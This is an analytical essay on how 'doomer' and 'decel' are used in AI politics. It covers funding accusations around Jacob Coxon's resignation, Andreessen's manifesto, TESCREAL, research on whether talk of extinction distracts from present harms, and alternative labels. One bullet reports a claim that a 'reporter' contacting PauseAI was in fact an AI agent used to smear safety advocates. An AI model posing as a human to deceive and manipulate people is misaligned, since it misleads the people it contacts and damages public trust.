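The fullest version came from Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) called Coxon a "long-time AGI doomer" who had joined the industry with his mind made up. In 2021, before working at any AI company, Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that reportedly took money from two effective altruist funds. In 2022 he reportedly received $20,159 from Good Ventures, the foundation behind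 Open Philanthropy. Goertzel also pointed to 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers service that had long advised people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within.

Goertzel conceded that the exact size of the grant was now "online gossip", since records of individual recipients no longer seemed to be public, and he thought Coxon's fears were heartfelt. His remaining claim, which is narrower than the title implies, is that Coxon was already worried about AI when he took the job, while the news coverage made it sound as if the job had frightened him. This is a fair correction if the details hold up. It gives little reason to think Coxon was paid to say what he said, and in the version of events Goertzel retells, Coxon quit two months before his shares vested.

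On 24 September Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that DEY., a public relations firm with many prominent safety advocates as clients, was booking Coxon's interviews. Coxon had insisted that he wasn't working with any outside organisation. One source said the firm had booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement. If this is right, Coxon's denial was misleading, and readers had an interest in knowing it. However, anonymous sources are difficult to check, and the newsletter is hardly neutral, having published Solana's essay about a "decel cult" in 2023.

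The accusation had also been used to warn conservatives off. Earlier in 2026, The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* accused "AI Doomsayers" of building a fake grassroots group called Humans First. The group had recruited a correspondent from Steve Bannon's show as a co-founder and got Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck to sign its founding document. Its accuser, Jordan Schachtel, said members of the Center for AI Safety had set up the group as a kind of Trojan horse, as NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reported. If the group hid who founded it, that deserved criticism. But Bannon and Beck are not easily led by Bay Area progressives, and presumably signed because they agreed with the document.

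Rich donors do support AI safety work, and they say so themselves. But Sacks also needs evidence that their money created the worry about AI, and he doesn't have it. A researcher who already fears AI will apply to a funder who shares that fear, so the payments would look the same whether the worry or the money came first.

### The claim that industry bought the backlash

Safety advocates made a very similar accusation in return. Johnston collected more than 10,000 tweets, identified dozens of accounts promoting the case against the safety movement, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. One was that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", another that AI safety belongs to the "woke left". All nine were old, and each spiked right after Coxon's resignation. Many of the loudest accounts had ties to the White House, to *All-In*, to Andreessen Horowitz, or to political groups such as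 Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. Alliance for the Future had been listed as an opponent of SB 1047 two years earlier.

Johnston is also an interested party, since he runs The Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against AI companies' misconduct. He searched for accounts that pushed the narrative, so his sample can show who they were but not how they compare with other accounts on the platform. One would also expect a spike after a thread with 173 million views, even without coordination. He acknowledged that some heavy posters had no known industry ties, including a few on the left who dismiss safety fears as industry hype, and that well-funded safety groups deserve scepticism.

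There is harder evidence of hidden promotion from earlier in 2026, although most of it comes from the same circle of critics:

- Anonymous accounts that posted offensive content and personal attacks had ties to people connected with Leading the Future, according to reporting by the journalist Taylor Lorenz and The Midas Project. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* turned this into a headline saying that the group had paid for them.
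- Influencers who attacked a Florida AI bill in similar terms had earlier taken part in promotions run by a marketing firm called Influenceable. Model Republic's *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign* admits that this is "not a smoking gun".
- A reporter named Michael Chen wrote to the campaign group PauseAI in February about "escalating anti-AI radicalism". PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* says that Chen was an AI agent working for a website whose ownership appeared to lead back to OpenAI.

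Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* reported in early summer 2026 that Leading the Future, whose backers include Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, had spent more than $22 million on the midterm primaries. Public First, which supports regulation, had spent more than $13 million. A former White House deputy chief of staff runs a third group, Innovation Council Action, which Sacks had publicly welcomed. It claimed to have $100 million and doesn't have to name its donors. Nearly three months after the group's launch, Transformer could find no record of it spending anything on elections, and its YouTube video had 15 views.

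Johnston has good evidence that people with an interest in unregulated AI amplified the September attacks, because many of them posted under their own names. His evidence that anyone directed them is much weaker. Investors in AI companies can dislike a proposal to slow those companies down without being told to, and Coxon's fear may likewise not have depended on a grant.

### "Doomer" and "decel" in official speech

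The table sets the recorded uses of the two labels beside the other attacks.

| Date | Speaker | Target | Words | Decision at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Garry Tan | Supporters of SB 1047 | "EA just doing EA things" | Whether California would pass the bill |
| August 2025 | David Sacks | People whose forecasts he thought had failed | "Doomers" | No particular bill |
| October 2025 | David Sacks | Jack Clark of Anthropic | "Regulatory capture strategy" | State regulation of AI |
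| November 2025 | David Sacks | Groups linked to effective altruism | "Doomer Industrial Complex" | State regulation of AI |
| Probably summer 2026 | 404 Media | Donald Trump | "Decel President" | Probably the controls on Anthropic's models |
| 14 September 2026 | Donald Trump | People who warn of an AI takeover | "Hoax" | Federal regulation and a slowdown |
| September 2026 | A Pentagon account | The safety movement | "Effective altruism" | Federal regulation and a slowdown |
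| September 2026 | An outside adviser's memo | Effective altruists, including Amodei | "AI-doom pipeline" | Federal regulation and the midterm elections |

"Doomer" was more common than "decel" in official speech. There is no dated example of an official saying "decel", though one may yet turn up among the many thousands of posts that officials have written on X. Official use of "doomer" depended heavily on Sacks, the only official in the table who used it. He came to government from the same world of technology investors that had spread the word in 2023. Basu and Scribner were both still quoting his "Doomer Industrial Complex" in September 2026, although it isn't clear that he repeated it that month.

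Headlines make "doomer" look like a more official term than it was. In January 2026, for example, Sacks warned that pessimism could make America lose the AI race, and Fortune (2026) described his target in its own words as the "so-called AI doomer mindset". Counting articles that mention both the White House and "doomers" would therefore overstate how often the administration used the word.

"Decel" was probably a poor label for politicians to use. Most voters would have needed to be told that it meant someone who wants AI to develop more slowly, and by September 2026 many of them would have found that position reasonable. Trump's officials chose "effective altruism" instead. Few voters knew that term either, but it let the officials talk about donors, Californians and shrimp welfare without discussing the speed of AI.

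## Which groups the labels lump together

Marc Andreessen listed ideas he considered enemies of progress in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October 2023. He wrote that a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life had been going on for six decades, and he gave twelve names for it. The first is "existential risk" and the second is "sustainability". The list also includes "trust and safety" (the work of keeping abuse and fraud off websites), "tech ethics", "risk management" and "de-growth", the view that rich economies should shrink to spare the planet.

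Andreessen named "deceleration" as an enemy in the manifesto but didn't use "doomer" or "decel". He ended with a list of "patron saints", headed by the Twitter accounts of Beff Jezos and bayeslord, the founders of effective accelerationism. A reader who used the manifesto to identify decels would group Eliezer Yudkowsky with content moderators, climate campaigners and bank risk officers.

### What the people on the list have in common

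Andreessen's example of nuclear power shows why he treated them as one group. In 1973 President Nixon called for a thousand nuclear power plants by the year 2000, and the country never built them. Andreessen blamed the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that a new technology should be held back until it is shown to be safe. Most opponents of nuclear power presumably meant well, but if a power company burned coal instead, it polluted the air regardless of their intentions.

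In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", Marc Andreessen wrote that he expected AI to prevent deaths from car crashes and pandemics. He concluded that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". A safety researcher, an ethics reviewer and an environmentalist look alike to an engineer who wants to build something, because any of them may ask the engineer to wait. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Trolling the Intelligentsia with Optimism*, a sympathetic reading of the manifesto, adds that more than 200 years of rising prosperity make such optimism seem obvious.

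Andreessen's argument is weaker on what these people want than on what they would hold back. He attributed to his enemies a "nihilistic wish" for "fewer people, less energy, and more suffering and death". Supporters of degrowth generally want rich countries to use less energy. But many people who worry about existential risk do so because they want a great many people to exist. One estimate popular with them, which the philosopher Émile Torres cites critically, is that the reachable universe could support 10<sup>58</sup> future lives, all of which extinction would prevent. Andreessen himself hoped for 50 billion people on Earth and far more on other planets. On population, he is much closer to those worried about existential risk, whom he listed first, than to the environmentalists he listed with them.

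### Noah Smith and decels by effect

About two weeks before the manifesto, the economics blogger Noah Smith had made a similar grouping in *Don't be a decel*, a Noahpinion post that applied the word to Americans who opposed Covid vaccines, solar power and AI. He also suggested that the most successful modern decel campaign was the one against nuclear power in the 1970s.

Vaccines were Smith's leading example. The scientists behind mRNA vaccines had just won a Nobel Prize, and the same technology was being tried against malaria and pancreatic cancer. Yet he reported that a third of Republicans said they were unvaccinated and 57% of those who had taken the vaccine said they regretted it. On solar power, he complained about people who kept reminding him that the sun doesn't always shine, as if energy analysts didn't know. He thought most fear of AI was about jobs, though he described "a few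 online 'rationalists'" as still screaming that it would kill everyone.

Smith suspected that these movements had a common cause. A decade of social conflict had left Americans unsure of their place in the country, so many resisted further change. Resentment of people with higher status added to this, with the left directing it mainly at technology founders and the right at scientists. If he is right, the groups are psychologically alike even though they disagree about politics and evidence. But this explains a sudden public mood better than it explains the rationalists, who were worrying about AI well before the 2010s.

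His broader premise was that people can be decels without intending it, if their attitudes and beliefs "end up working in that direction". It is reasonable to judge behaviour by its effects, since someone who objects to every proposed block of flats in his town obstructs housing even if he says he supports it.

Labeling people by their effects is difficult because those effects are hard to trace, and a delay can end up helping an industry. Suppose an inspector closes a nuclear plant for a month to replace a faulty valve. She has delayed some electricity, but if the valve would have caused a meltdown that turned voters against nuclear power for thirty years, she has done more for the industry than its advocates have. To call her a decel based on her effect, Smith would have to know what would have happened without her.

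Justen writes that the man most responsible for warning the world about extinction from AI also helped launch Google DeepMind, one of the companies racing to build AI. He appears to mean Yudkowsky, who, judged only by his effect on AI, may have sped it up more than any of the accelerationists who call him a decel.

### Does slowing one technology mean opposing technology?

Smith didn't treat every request for caution as decelerationist. He thought it was legitimate to criticise vaccine mandates or to worry that the vaccines' rushed approval had set a bad precedent. He objected to the vaccines' opponents because they ignored the evidence and relied on "quack theories". So his examples are people who both slow a technology and argue badly, but "decel" refers only to the slowing.

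Readers objected in the comments that the people warning of extinction included many computer scientists and engineers. One comment agreed with him about most kinds of progress, "but AI is different". This may be true, but an opponent of nuclear power would have said the same about reactors in 1975, and anyone who opposes a particular technology can claim to love technology in general.

One way to test the claim is to ask what would change the person's mind. Anna, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, would stop supporting a slowdown if a good enough safety result cut her estimate to 0.5%. Someone who would oppose a vaccine whatever the trials found can't name a result that would change their mind. Another way is to ask what the person thinks of other technologies. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan mentions people who work on vaccines while worrying that everything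 will be pointless when the world ends. They may well want AI slowed, but it would be strange to group them with people who oppose vaccines.

Andreessen has a better reply than Smith does. He called AI a "universal problem solver", and if he is right, slowing AI, unlike slowing a single drug, would also delay vaccines, batteries and everything else. Even someone who wanted to slow only AI would then be holding back other technologies. Many safety advocates also expect AI to be extraordinarily general and powerful, which is a large part of why they fear it. But they dispute his conclusion, because AI would deliver none of these benefits if it killed everyone.

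Asking for slower AI development doesn't make someone an opponent of technology, although a slowdown could mean giving up a great deal. Smith himself leaves room for such a request in *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, where he writes that technology usually makes life better for most people, but not always. Calling someone a decel doesn't address whether AI is one of the exceptions.

### Five positions on three questions

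Forecast, policy and attitude are separate questions. Even with only yes-or-no answers, they allow eight combinations, and "doomer" and "decel" are two words for all of them. The table gives the answers of four people and one group that the labels, or lists like Andreessen's, lump together.

| Who | Forecast | Policy | Attitude to technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Above 95% for an AI catastrophe | An indefinite, worldwide halt to large AI training runs | Once wanted the Singularity "as fast as possible"; now fears this one technology |
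| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 20% for human extinction from AI | In 2023, signed a call to make the risk a global priority | Helped to invent modern AI |
| Timnit Gebru | Rejects the extinction story; stresses harms happening now | Rules on data, labour and transparency | Calls herself a "technologist" |
| Émile Torres | Global catastrophe "almost certainly a matter of when" if technology keeps its pace | Slow or stop innovation; end economic growth | Critical of "technophilic" trends |
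| Opponents of Covid vaccines, as Noahpinion describes them | Vaccines do massive harm | Resist vaccines | Hostile to vaccines; otherwise unclear |

Yudkowsky and Hinton are the closest pair, but even they differ on how likely extinction is and what to do about it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hinton puts the chance of AI causing extinction at no more than 20%, and the May 2023 statement he signed includes no call to slow down. Yudkowsky expects the worst and wants a halt. Calling both of them doomers conveys little more than that both are worried.

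Dario Amodei is enthusiastic about technology but also considers the risk from AI fairly high. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024), he put the chance that AI could destroy humanity at 10% to 25% and said that otherwise things would go "really, really great".

Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on algorithmic bias, falls under "tech ethics" on Andreessen's list, but she doesn't share the forecast at all. The March 2023 letter calling for a pause cited *Stochastic Parrots*, a paper she co-wrote on the dangers of language models, and she and three co-authors publicly objected. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking AI-generated media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic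 Parrots*, on the site of DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they wrote that the harms come from "the acts of people and corporations" and asked for transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour.

She doesn't dislike technology either. "I'm a technologist, I'm just trying to work on building these things," she said in a public conversation with Torres in 2023, which Truthdig transcribed as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* In an interview for the AI Now Institute before India's 2026 AI summit, she criticised the industry's habit of building "one giant model". She objects to one way of making AI, particularly to who pays for it and who profits.

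Gebru's policies could still slow the large companies down. In the Truthdig conversation, she proposed that companies should have to prove they weren't using stolen data and get people to opt in before training on their work. Billions of web pages have no easily reachable owner to ask, so an opt-in rule might delay the biggest models by far more than the six months the March letter requested. By Smith's test of effects, she could therefore be more of a decel than some of the letter's signers.

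Torres fits "decel" best. Brennan quotes an article in which Torres warns of catastrophe and proposes "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". In another, by Brennan's account, Torres calls for an end to economic growth and to attempts to "subjugate and control" nature. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Brennan, a hostile reader, allows that Torres may have overstated their own views. Taken at face value, these views are close to what Andreessen meant by "de-growth", with the addition of a forecast of catastrophe and a wish to stop AI. Torres is also one of the fiercest critics of the people usually called doomers.

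The vaccine opponents Smith describes fit the labels worst. He is hostile to them, so his description can't replace their own account. Even as he describes them, they make their case mainly on social media, which suggests that they don't object to most new technology. He says nothing that implies they have a view on whether AI will cause extinction.

### What surveys can add

The table's five rows can't show how common each combination is. Surveys have mostly asked experts about risk, not how they feel about technology. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), itself a survey of AI experts, describes two earlier projects on the dangers of AI: the AI Impacts survey of thousands of researchers who publish at a leading machine-learning conference, and about 100 structured interviews by Vael Gates. None of the three directly measures whether safety researchers or effective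 altruists are fond of technology.

The AI Impacts results offer some indirect evidence. The respondents build AI or study how to build it, so few of them are likely to dislike technology much. Their median estimate was 5%, which means at least half of them answered 5% or more. Many people who take the danger seriously therefore work on the technology they are worried about.

The 2025 survey also found that experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Safety advocates may take this as evidence that the arguments persuade people who study them, but it could equally be that people who are already worried read more about the subject. Either explanation counts against the idea that the worry comes from a dislike of technology, since everyone surveyed had chosen a career in AI.

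### TESCREAL, or the same trick in reverse

In 2023 Gebru and Torres coined "TESCREAL", an acronym for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are roughly about using technology to improve or replace humans and to settle space. Rationalism and effective altruism are behind much of AI safety, and longtermism is the view that effects on the distant future matter enormously in ethics.

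The acronym groups doomers with the people trying to build AI as fast as possible. In the Truthdig conversation, Torres said that the two camps imagine much the same future, in which people become digital, live forever and colonise space, and differ mainly over how likely AI is to kill everyone first. Gebru called them "two sides of the same coin".

Their evidence concerns both ideas and money. Gebru described a cycle, repeating every few years, in which fear of AI leads to another company building it. Investors who were excited and frightened by superintelligence, including Elon Musk, funded DeepMind. When Google bought it, some of them panicked and set up OpenAI to build AI more safely. People who thought OpenAI wasn't careful enough left to found Anthropic, which raised hundreds of millions of dollars from Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who made his fortune in cryptocurrency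 and turned out to be a fraud. Musk then signed the pause letter and started another AI company.

That history is hard for safety advocates to dismiss, and some of them regret it. It also supports the point about Yudkowsky and DeepMind. But Gebru and Torres go further and trace the whole bundle through transhumanism to eugenics, the movement to breed "better" human beings. Eugenics and transhumanism are historically linked, but that link is of very little use in understanding an effective altruist who buys malaria nets, or Hinton, who, as Gebru acknowledged, had not been part of the bundle.

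In a reply published in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, Brennan agrees that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that outsiders can easily miss. Both think that human minds aren't unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech.

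The comparison also shows where the acronym goes wrong. A peasant who concluded that the two parties wanted the same thing would badly misunderstand any actual election. Similarly, Yudkowsky wants to stop the research that Andreessen invests in. Brennan adds that many effective altruists accept the case for worrying about AI but have no interest in transhumanism, while Torres tends to write as if anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs holds them all.

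Andreessen seems to have enjoyed the name "TESCREAList", which his Twitter profile had included for a while by June 2023 (Torres, 2023, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*). The label covered both him and Yudkowsky. Four months later, he published a list of hostile ideas that began with "existential risk" and put Yudkowsky on the same side as Gebru.

Both groupings reflect real similarities. Andreessen grouped people who might hold back technology, so Yudkowsky and Gebru landed together. Gebru and Torres sorted people by the future they imagine, which put Yudkowsky with Andreessen. Andreessen's grouping has some use for an investor who wants to know who might support a new regulation. It is less useful for predicting which regulation they would support, since Gebru would start with data and labour and Yudkowsky with the size of training runs. A historian of Silicon Valley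 would find Gebru and Torres's grouping, TESCREAL, more useful. The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman used it that way in Prospect in January 2024, arguing that readers needed it to follow a debate that might otherwise seem "esoteric, if not entirely insane".

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

AI ethics critics resist any association with doomers partly because they think talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. In a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Gebru said that when CNN asked Hinton about her concerns over language models, he replied that they were minuscule compared with his.

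Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, none of whom took part in more than one. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

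Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like *The New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

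The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, they also slightly raised ratings of its capability to cause present harms, by 0.18 points. The critics' distraction argument, applied to individual readers, predicts that concern about present harms would fall. In every group of the third experiment, people rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

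One result points the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi were testing many hypotheses, and some would look significant by luck. After they adjusted for this, the probability of seeing such a result by chance was 5.1%, just above the usual 5% cut-off.

They measured the same thing again in the larger third experiment and found a rise of 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Their figures imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as big as 0.42 looks unlikely among the Americans they sampled. The third experiment had no British participants, so a real effect in Britain remains possible.

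Overall, this is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim, that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also much less exposure than years of news coverage.

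The critics' main complaint, however, is about institutions. Legislators can hold only so many hearings, and foundations have limited budgets. The research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Hoes and Gilardi's finding is evidence against distraction among individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It discusses the finding alongside work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can leave documented harms out of view.

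A survey of readers can't settle that, because it depends on what the money and the hearings would otherwise have gone to, and the answer probably differs between the two. Effective altruist donors who stopped funding AI safety might well turn to pandemics or malaria before algorithmic bias, so their grants may have taken little from Gebru's field. AI safety is more likely to have taken legislators' time from it. If a committee holds only one AI hearing in a year and spends it on superintelligence, it holds none on facial recognition, though that hearing could also lead to rules, such as audits, that help with both.

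### People who fit neither camp

By 2026 the camps of doomers, accelerationists and ethics critics no longer included everyone who wanted to restrain AI. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an earlier essay, had described only three groups. NPR's guide of September 2026 described a wider range of voices, and Justen noted that Steve Bannon and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren had ended up on the same side of an AI bill. Bannon and Warren have little in common with each other or with Yudkowsky.

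The journalist Jasmine Sun calls one of the newer groups "AI populists". In an interview Qureshi recorded in June 2026, she discussed people who see AI as the latest way for corporate elites to gather power at everyone else's expense. In the United States they have mostly protested and voted against data centres. A few people have turned to violence, throwing a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house and firing on the home of a politician who had backed a data centre.

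A populist of this kind need not believe that AI poses an existential risk. She may think AI is overrated, as many ethics critics do, or fear that it will be good enough to take her job. She may have no objection to other technologies, such as solar panels and vaccines. But if her town votes down a data centre, she has delayed some computing power, which most signatories of the March 2023 letter have not done. By Smith's test of effects, she is a decel.

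## Objections to the labels and the search for other names

Some of the people these labels lump together have tried to replace them. Nearly all their arguments concern "doomer", the more common of the two. The fullest case against it is a 2023 post, "Some reasons to not say 'Doomer'", by a LessWrong member who writes as Ruby. Ruby argued that the word turns a belief into an identity, that outsiders chose it, that many people mean it as an insult, and that nobody agrees on what it means.

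### Ruby's four reasons

Ruby thought a belief about AI should have the form "given the evidence I have, I think X", so that new evidence can change it. "I am a doomer" sounds more like a permanent fact about the speaker. Ruby quoted the programmer and essayist Paul Graham, who thinks arguments about politics and religion go nowhere because people treat their views as part of their identity. Suppose a good safety result cuts Anna's p(doom) from 5% to 0.5%. If friends and opponents have spent two years calling her a doomer, changing her mind means leaving a group as well as giving people a new number.

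Masley (2026), in *Thinking about the future of AI shouldn't feel like choosing options*, gives some support to the idea that beliefs about AI come with identities. He admits to being strongly motivated by "the type of guy I'd be" if he held a given belief. He wants to be as far as possible from the Unabomber, who killed people in a campaign against industrial technology, and this draws him towards optimistic views. The pull therefore affects optimists too, and Masley felt it without anyone labelling him. One of Ruby's commenters blamed Twitter and expected that dropping one word would make almost no difference.

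Another reader objected that every group label has this fault. Ruby replied that "rationalist" and "effective altruist" are names for broad outlooks, which people choose for themselves. A view about AI risk is narrower, and people may need to revise it often.

The word came from outsiders, and Ruby wrote that in many other areas people would frown on giving a group a name its members hadn't chosen and mostly didn't use. This is a point about manners, and in politics groups are often given names they didn't choose. Ruby also acknowledged that although worried people seldom call themselves doomers, that may only be because friends who share a belief don't need a word for it.

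Ruby conceded that plenty of people who say "doomer" mean no harm, as the reports of neutral use in Berkeley offices suggest. But readers can't see a writer's intentions, and people who feel ridiculed are unlikely to listen. Ruby suggested that people who were only trying to describe something find another term. One commenter went further and called the word a slur meant to trivialize an argument so that people can ignore it. On this view, readers should treat anyone who uses the word as unserious. Readers who did so would dismiss Scott Alexander, who used it in a headline about his own worries.

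The best of the four reasons is that the label has no agreed meaning. The people Ruby asked at a party couldn't agree on what it meant, and such a word misleads listeners even when everyone using it is friendly.

### What critics could say instead

A critic of the safety movement replied in the comments that people need a name for it, because its members were spending tens of millions of dollars a year on "a very significant political program" and others were bound to discuss them. The members used to call themselves the AI safety community, but Yudkowsky had recently campaigned to drop that name, and few people had adopted his replacement. Since people would object to "AI safety" as inaccurate and to "doomer" as rude, the critic chose "doomer" and offered to switch as soon as the group agreed on a better name.

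The complaint was reasonable in 2023, but Yudkowsky couldn't make everyone else stop using "AI safety". When David Sacks and an OpenAI executive questioned their critics' motives in October 2025, a headline called those critics "AI safety advocates", and readers presumably understood the term.

A speaker can also avoid choosing a label by using a longer description. Ruby suggested phrases such as "people who think AI is worth worrying about", and thought their length might be an advantage because it makes talking about people take slightly more effort than talking about their arguments.

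Ruby offered two terms for people who needed something short. An "AI pessimist" thinks bad outcomes are quite likely, and someone who is "AI concerned" thinks they could be bad enough to worry about. Ben, at 90%, would be a pessimist and Anna would be concerned, but "doomer" doesn't distinguish between them.

"AI pessimist" is too broad because it also describes people who reject talk of doom. A commenter gave the example of Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots* and are very pessimistic about AI but harshly critical of the doomers.

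The objection still applied in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and told the broadcaster Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, defended Coxon against personal smears and agreed that AI was already doing harm, but thought constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made things worse. Four days later, Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complained that a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons, while technology executives get very rich. Marcus and Lennard are both gloomy about AI as it is now, so "AI pessimist" would group them with the people they were criticising.

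Another commenter found the term too narrow. This person used "doomer" for a cluster of beliefs common at MIRI, starting with pessimism, and wondered whether "MIRI-style pessimist" would work instead.

Unlike "doomer", "AI concerned" doesn't exaggerate, but it describes almost everyone. Most Americans in the *Politico* poll of September 2026 would qualify, and many others worry about their jobs. The term also isn't a noun, so a reporter would have to write "the AI concerned".

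Rob Bensinger of MIRI proposed a more exact scheme in 2024, based on p(doom):

- "AGI risk fractionalists" are below 2%.
- The "AGI-wary" are at around 2% to 20%.
- The "AGI-alarmed" are at around 20% to 80%.
- The "AGI-grim" are above 80%.

Anna starts out AGI-wary and Ben AGI-grim. After the good safety result, Anna's 0.5% makes her a fractionalist and Ben's 47% makes him AGI-alarmed, so their labels would change with the evidence. Bensinger also suggested separate words for views on whether and when anyone should build AGI, which keeps forecasts separate from policy views. The scheme works well for a survey. In conversation, a speaker would have to explain the bands to most listeners and might as well give the number.

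### "AI notkilleveryoneism"

Yudkowsky replaced the term "AI safety" with "AI notkilleveryoneism". He felt the older name had drifted to cover "short-term publishable, fundable, 'relatable' topics" associated with the academic left. One of Ruby's readers guessed he meant the work of Gebru and her allies. Another thought he was wrong, because people usually call that work AI ethics.

The meaning of "AI safety" did drift, although safety advocates helped cause it. One researcher who has long worried about extinction recalls that the field adopted the term around 2015 partly to gain respectability, since it also covered ordinary engineering problems. This worked well enough that other researchers later started saying "AI existential safety" to recover the original meaning. When companies began making language models safer, racial and gender bias were among their main targets. "AI alignment"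 has drifted too. A colleague recently told the same researcher, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and might have said the reverse five years earlier.

"Notkilleveryoneism" is hard to stretch this way. Someone who makes a chatbot more polite can call the work AI safety, but can't plausibly claim to be stopping the chatbot from killing everyone. The name was in use by 10 May 2023, when Worley (2023) published *AI Notkilleveryoneism*, a short post welcoming the franker discussion that had followed the March open letter.

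"AI notkilleveryoneism" never became a normal name for the field. Nobody seems to have studied why, but there are some likely reasons. The name has seven syllables, not counting "AI", and sounds like a joke, so it would not suit a grant application or a minister's speech, though it suited a Twitter account called AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes. Opponents also had no reason to adopt it, because it implies that they don't mind if everyone dies.

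Some safety advocates also thought the name was inaccurate. One LessWrong commenter put the chance that AI would kill literally everyone at below 50% even if it seized control, because it might be slightly kind or have reasons to bargain with people. The commenter still saw a substantial chance of at least a billion deaths, but thought the name was misleading for anyone who expected survivors. They compared it to someone who works on limiting Vladimir Putin's power describing the job as stopping him from killing everybody in the United States.

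An objection from the other side is that the name leaves out existential catastrophes that people would survive. Worley hinted at this, remarking that it still felt weird to talk about stakes "higher than merely killing all humans".

### Vitalik Buterin's "d/acc"

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a name for a position between the camps. He published *My techno-optimism* on 27 November 2023, and Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, described it as a response to that month's fight at OpenAI.

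Buterin called his position "d/acc". He wrote that the "d" could stand for many things, "particularly, defense, decentralization, democracy and differential" (quoted in Nielsen, 2023, *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*). "Differential" means speeding up some technologies more than others. Unchained stressed that the "d" does not stand for "deceleration", and quoted Buterin calling d/acc "a subspecies of e/acc" that was more selective.

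Buterin illustrated the difference with three drawings, which he described in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. In the accelerationists' version, a bear chases someone along a single road towards a bright castle, so anyone who slows down dies. The pessimists' version has no bear, and the road leads to a dark castle, so the person would do better to stop. In Buterin's own version, there is a bear, but the road forks, with a castle at the end of each branch. The person has to keep moving and choose the right branch.

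His right branch held technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as clean indoor air, quickly made vaccines and secure software. In *Vitalik's new article*, a review of d/acc's first year, Buterin (2025) explained the idea's three main parts by removing each in turn. Without the emphasis on defence, d/acc is much the same as effective accelerationism. Without decentralisation, it accepts central control as the price of safety. Without acceleration, it becomes an attempt to slow technology or shrink the economy. He thought this would be very costly, and that it wouldn't last because whoever cheated would get ahead.

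Both camps liked Buterin's essay. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, thought it might be the only thing that both Marc Andreessen and AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes had ever shared approvingly. Buterin said this was because he had taken two fears seriously. Safety advocates worry that AI will kill everyone, and many of their opponents worry that efforts to prevent this will create an inescapable world government.

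His p(doom) was around 10% when he wrote the essay and had fallen to 8% or 9% by the interview. He is AGI-wary on Bensinger's scale, and some of the guests at Ruby's party would have called him a doomer, but accelerationists still praised him. His reputation as a builder helped, as did his long opening argument that technology has made life much better. The name may also have helped, since it borrows half of the accelerationists' name.

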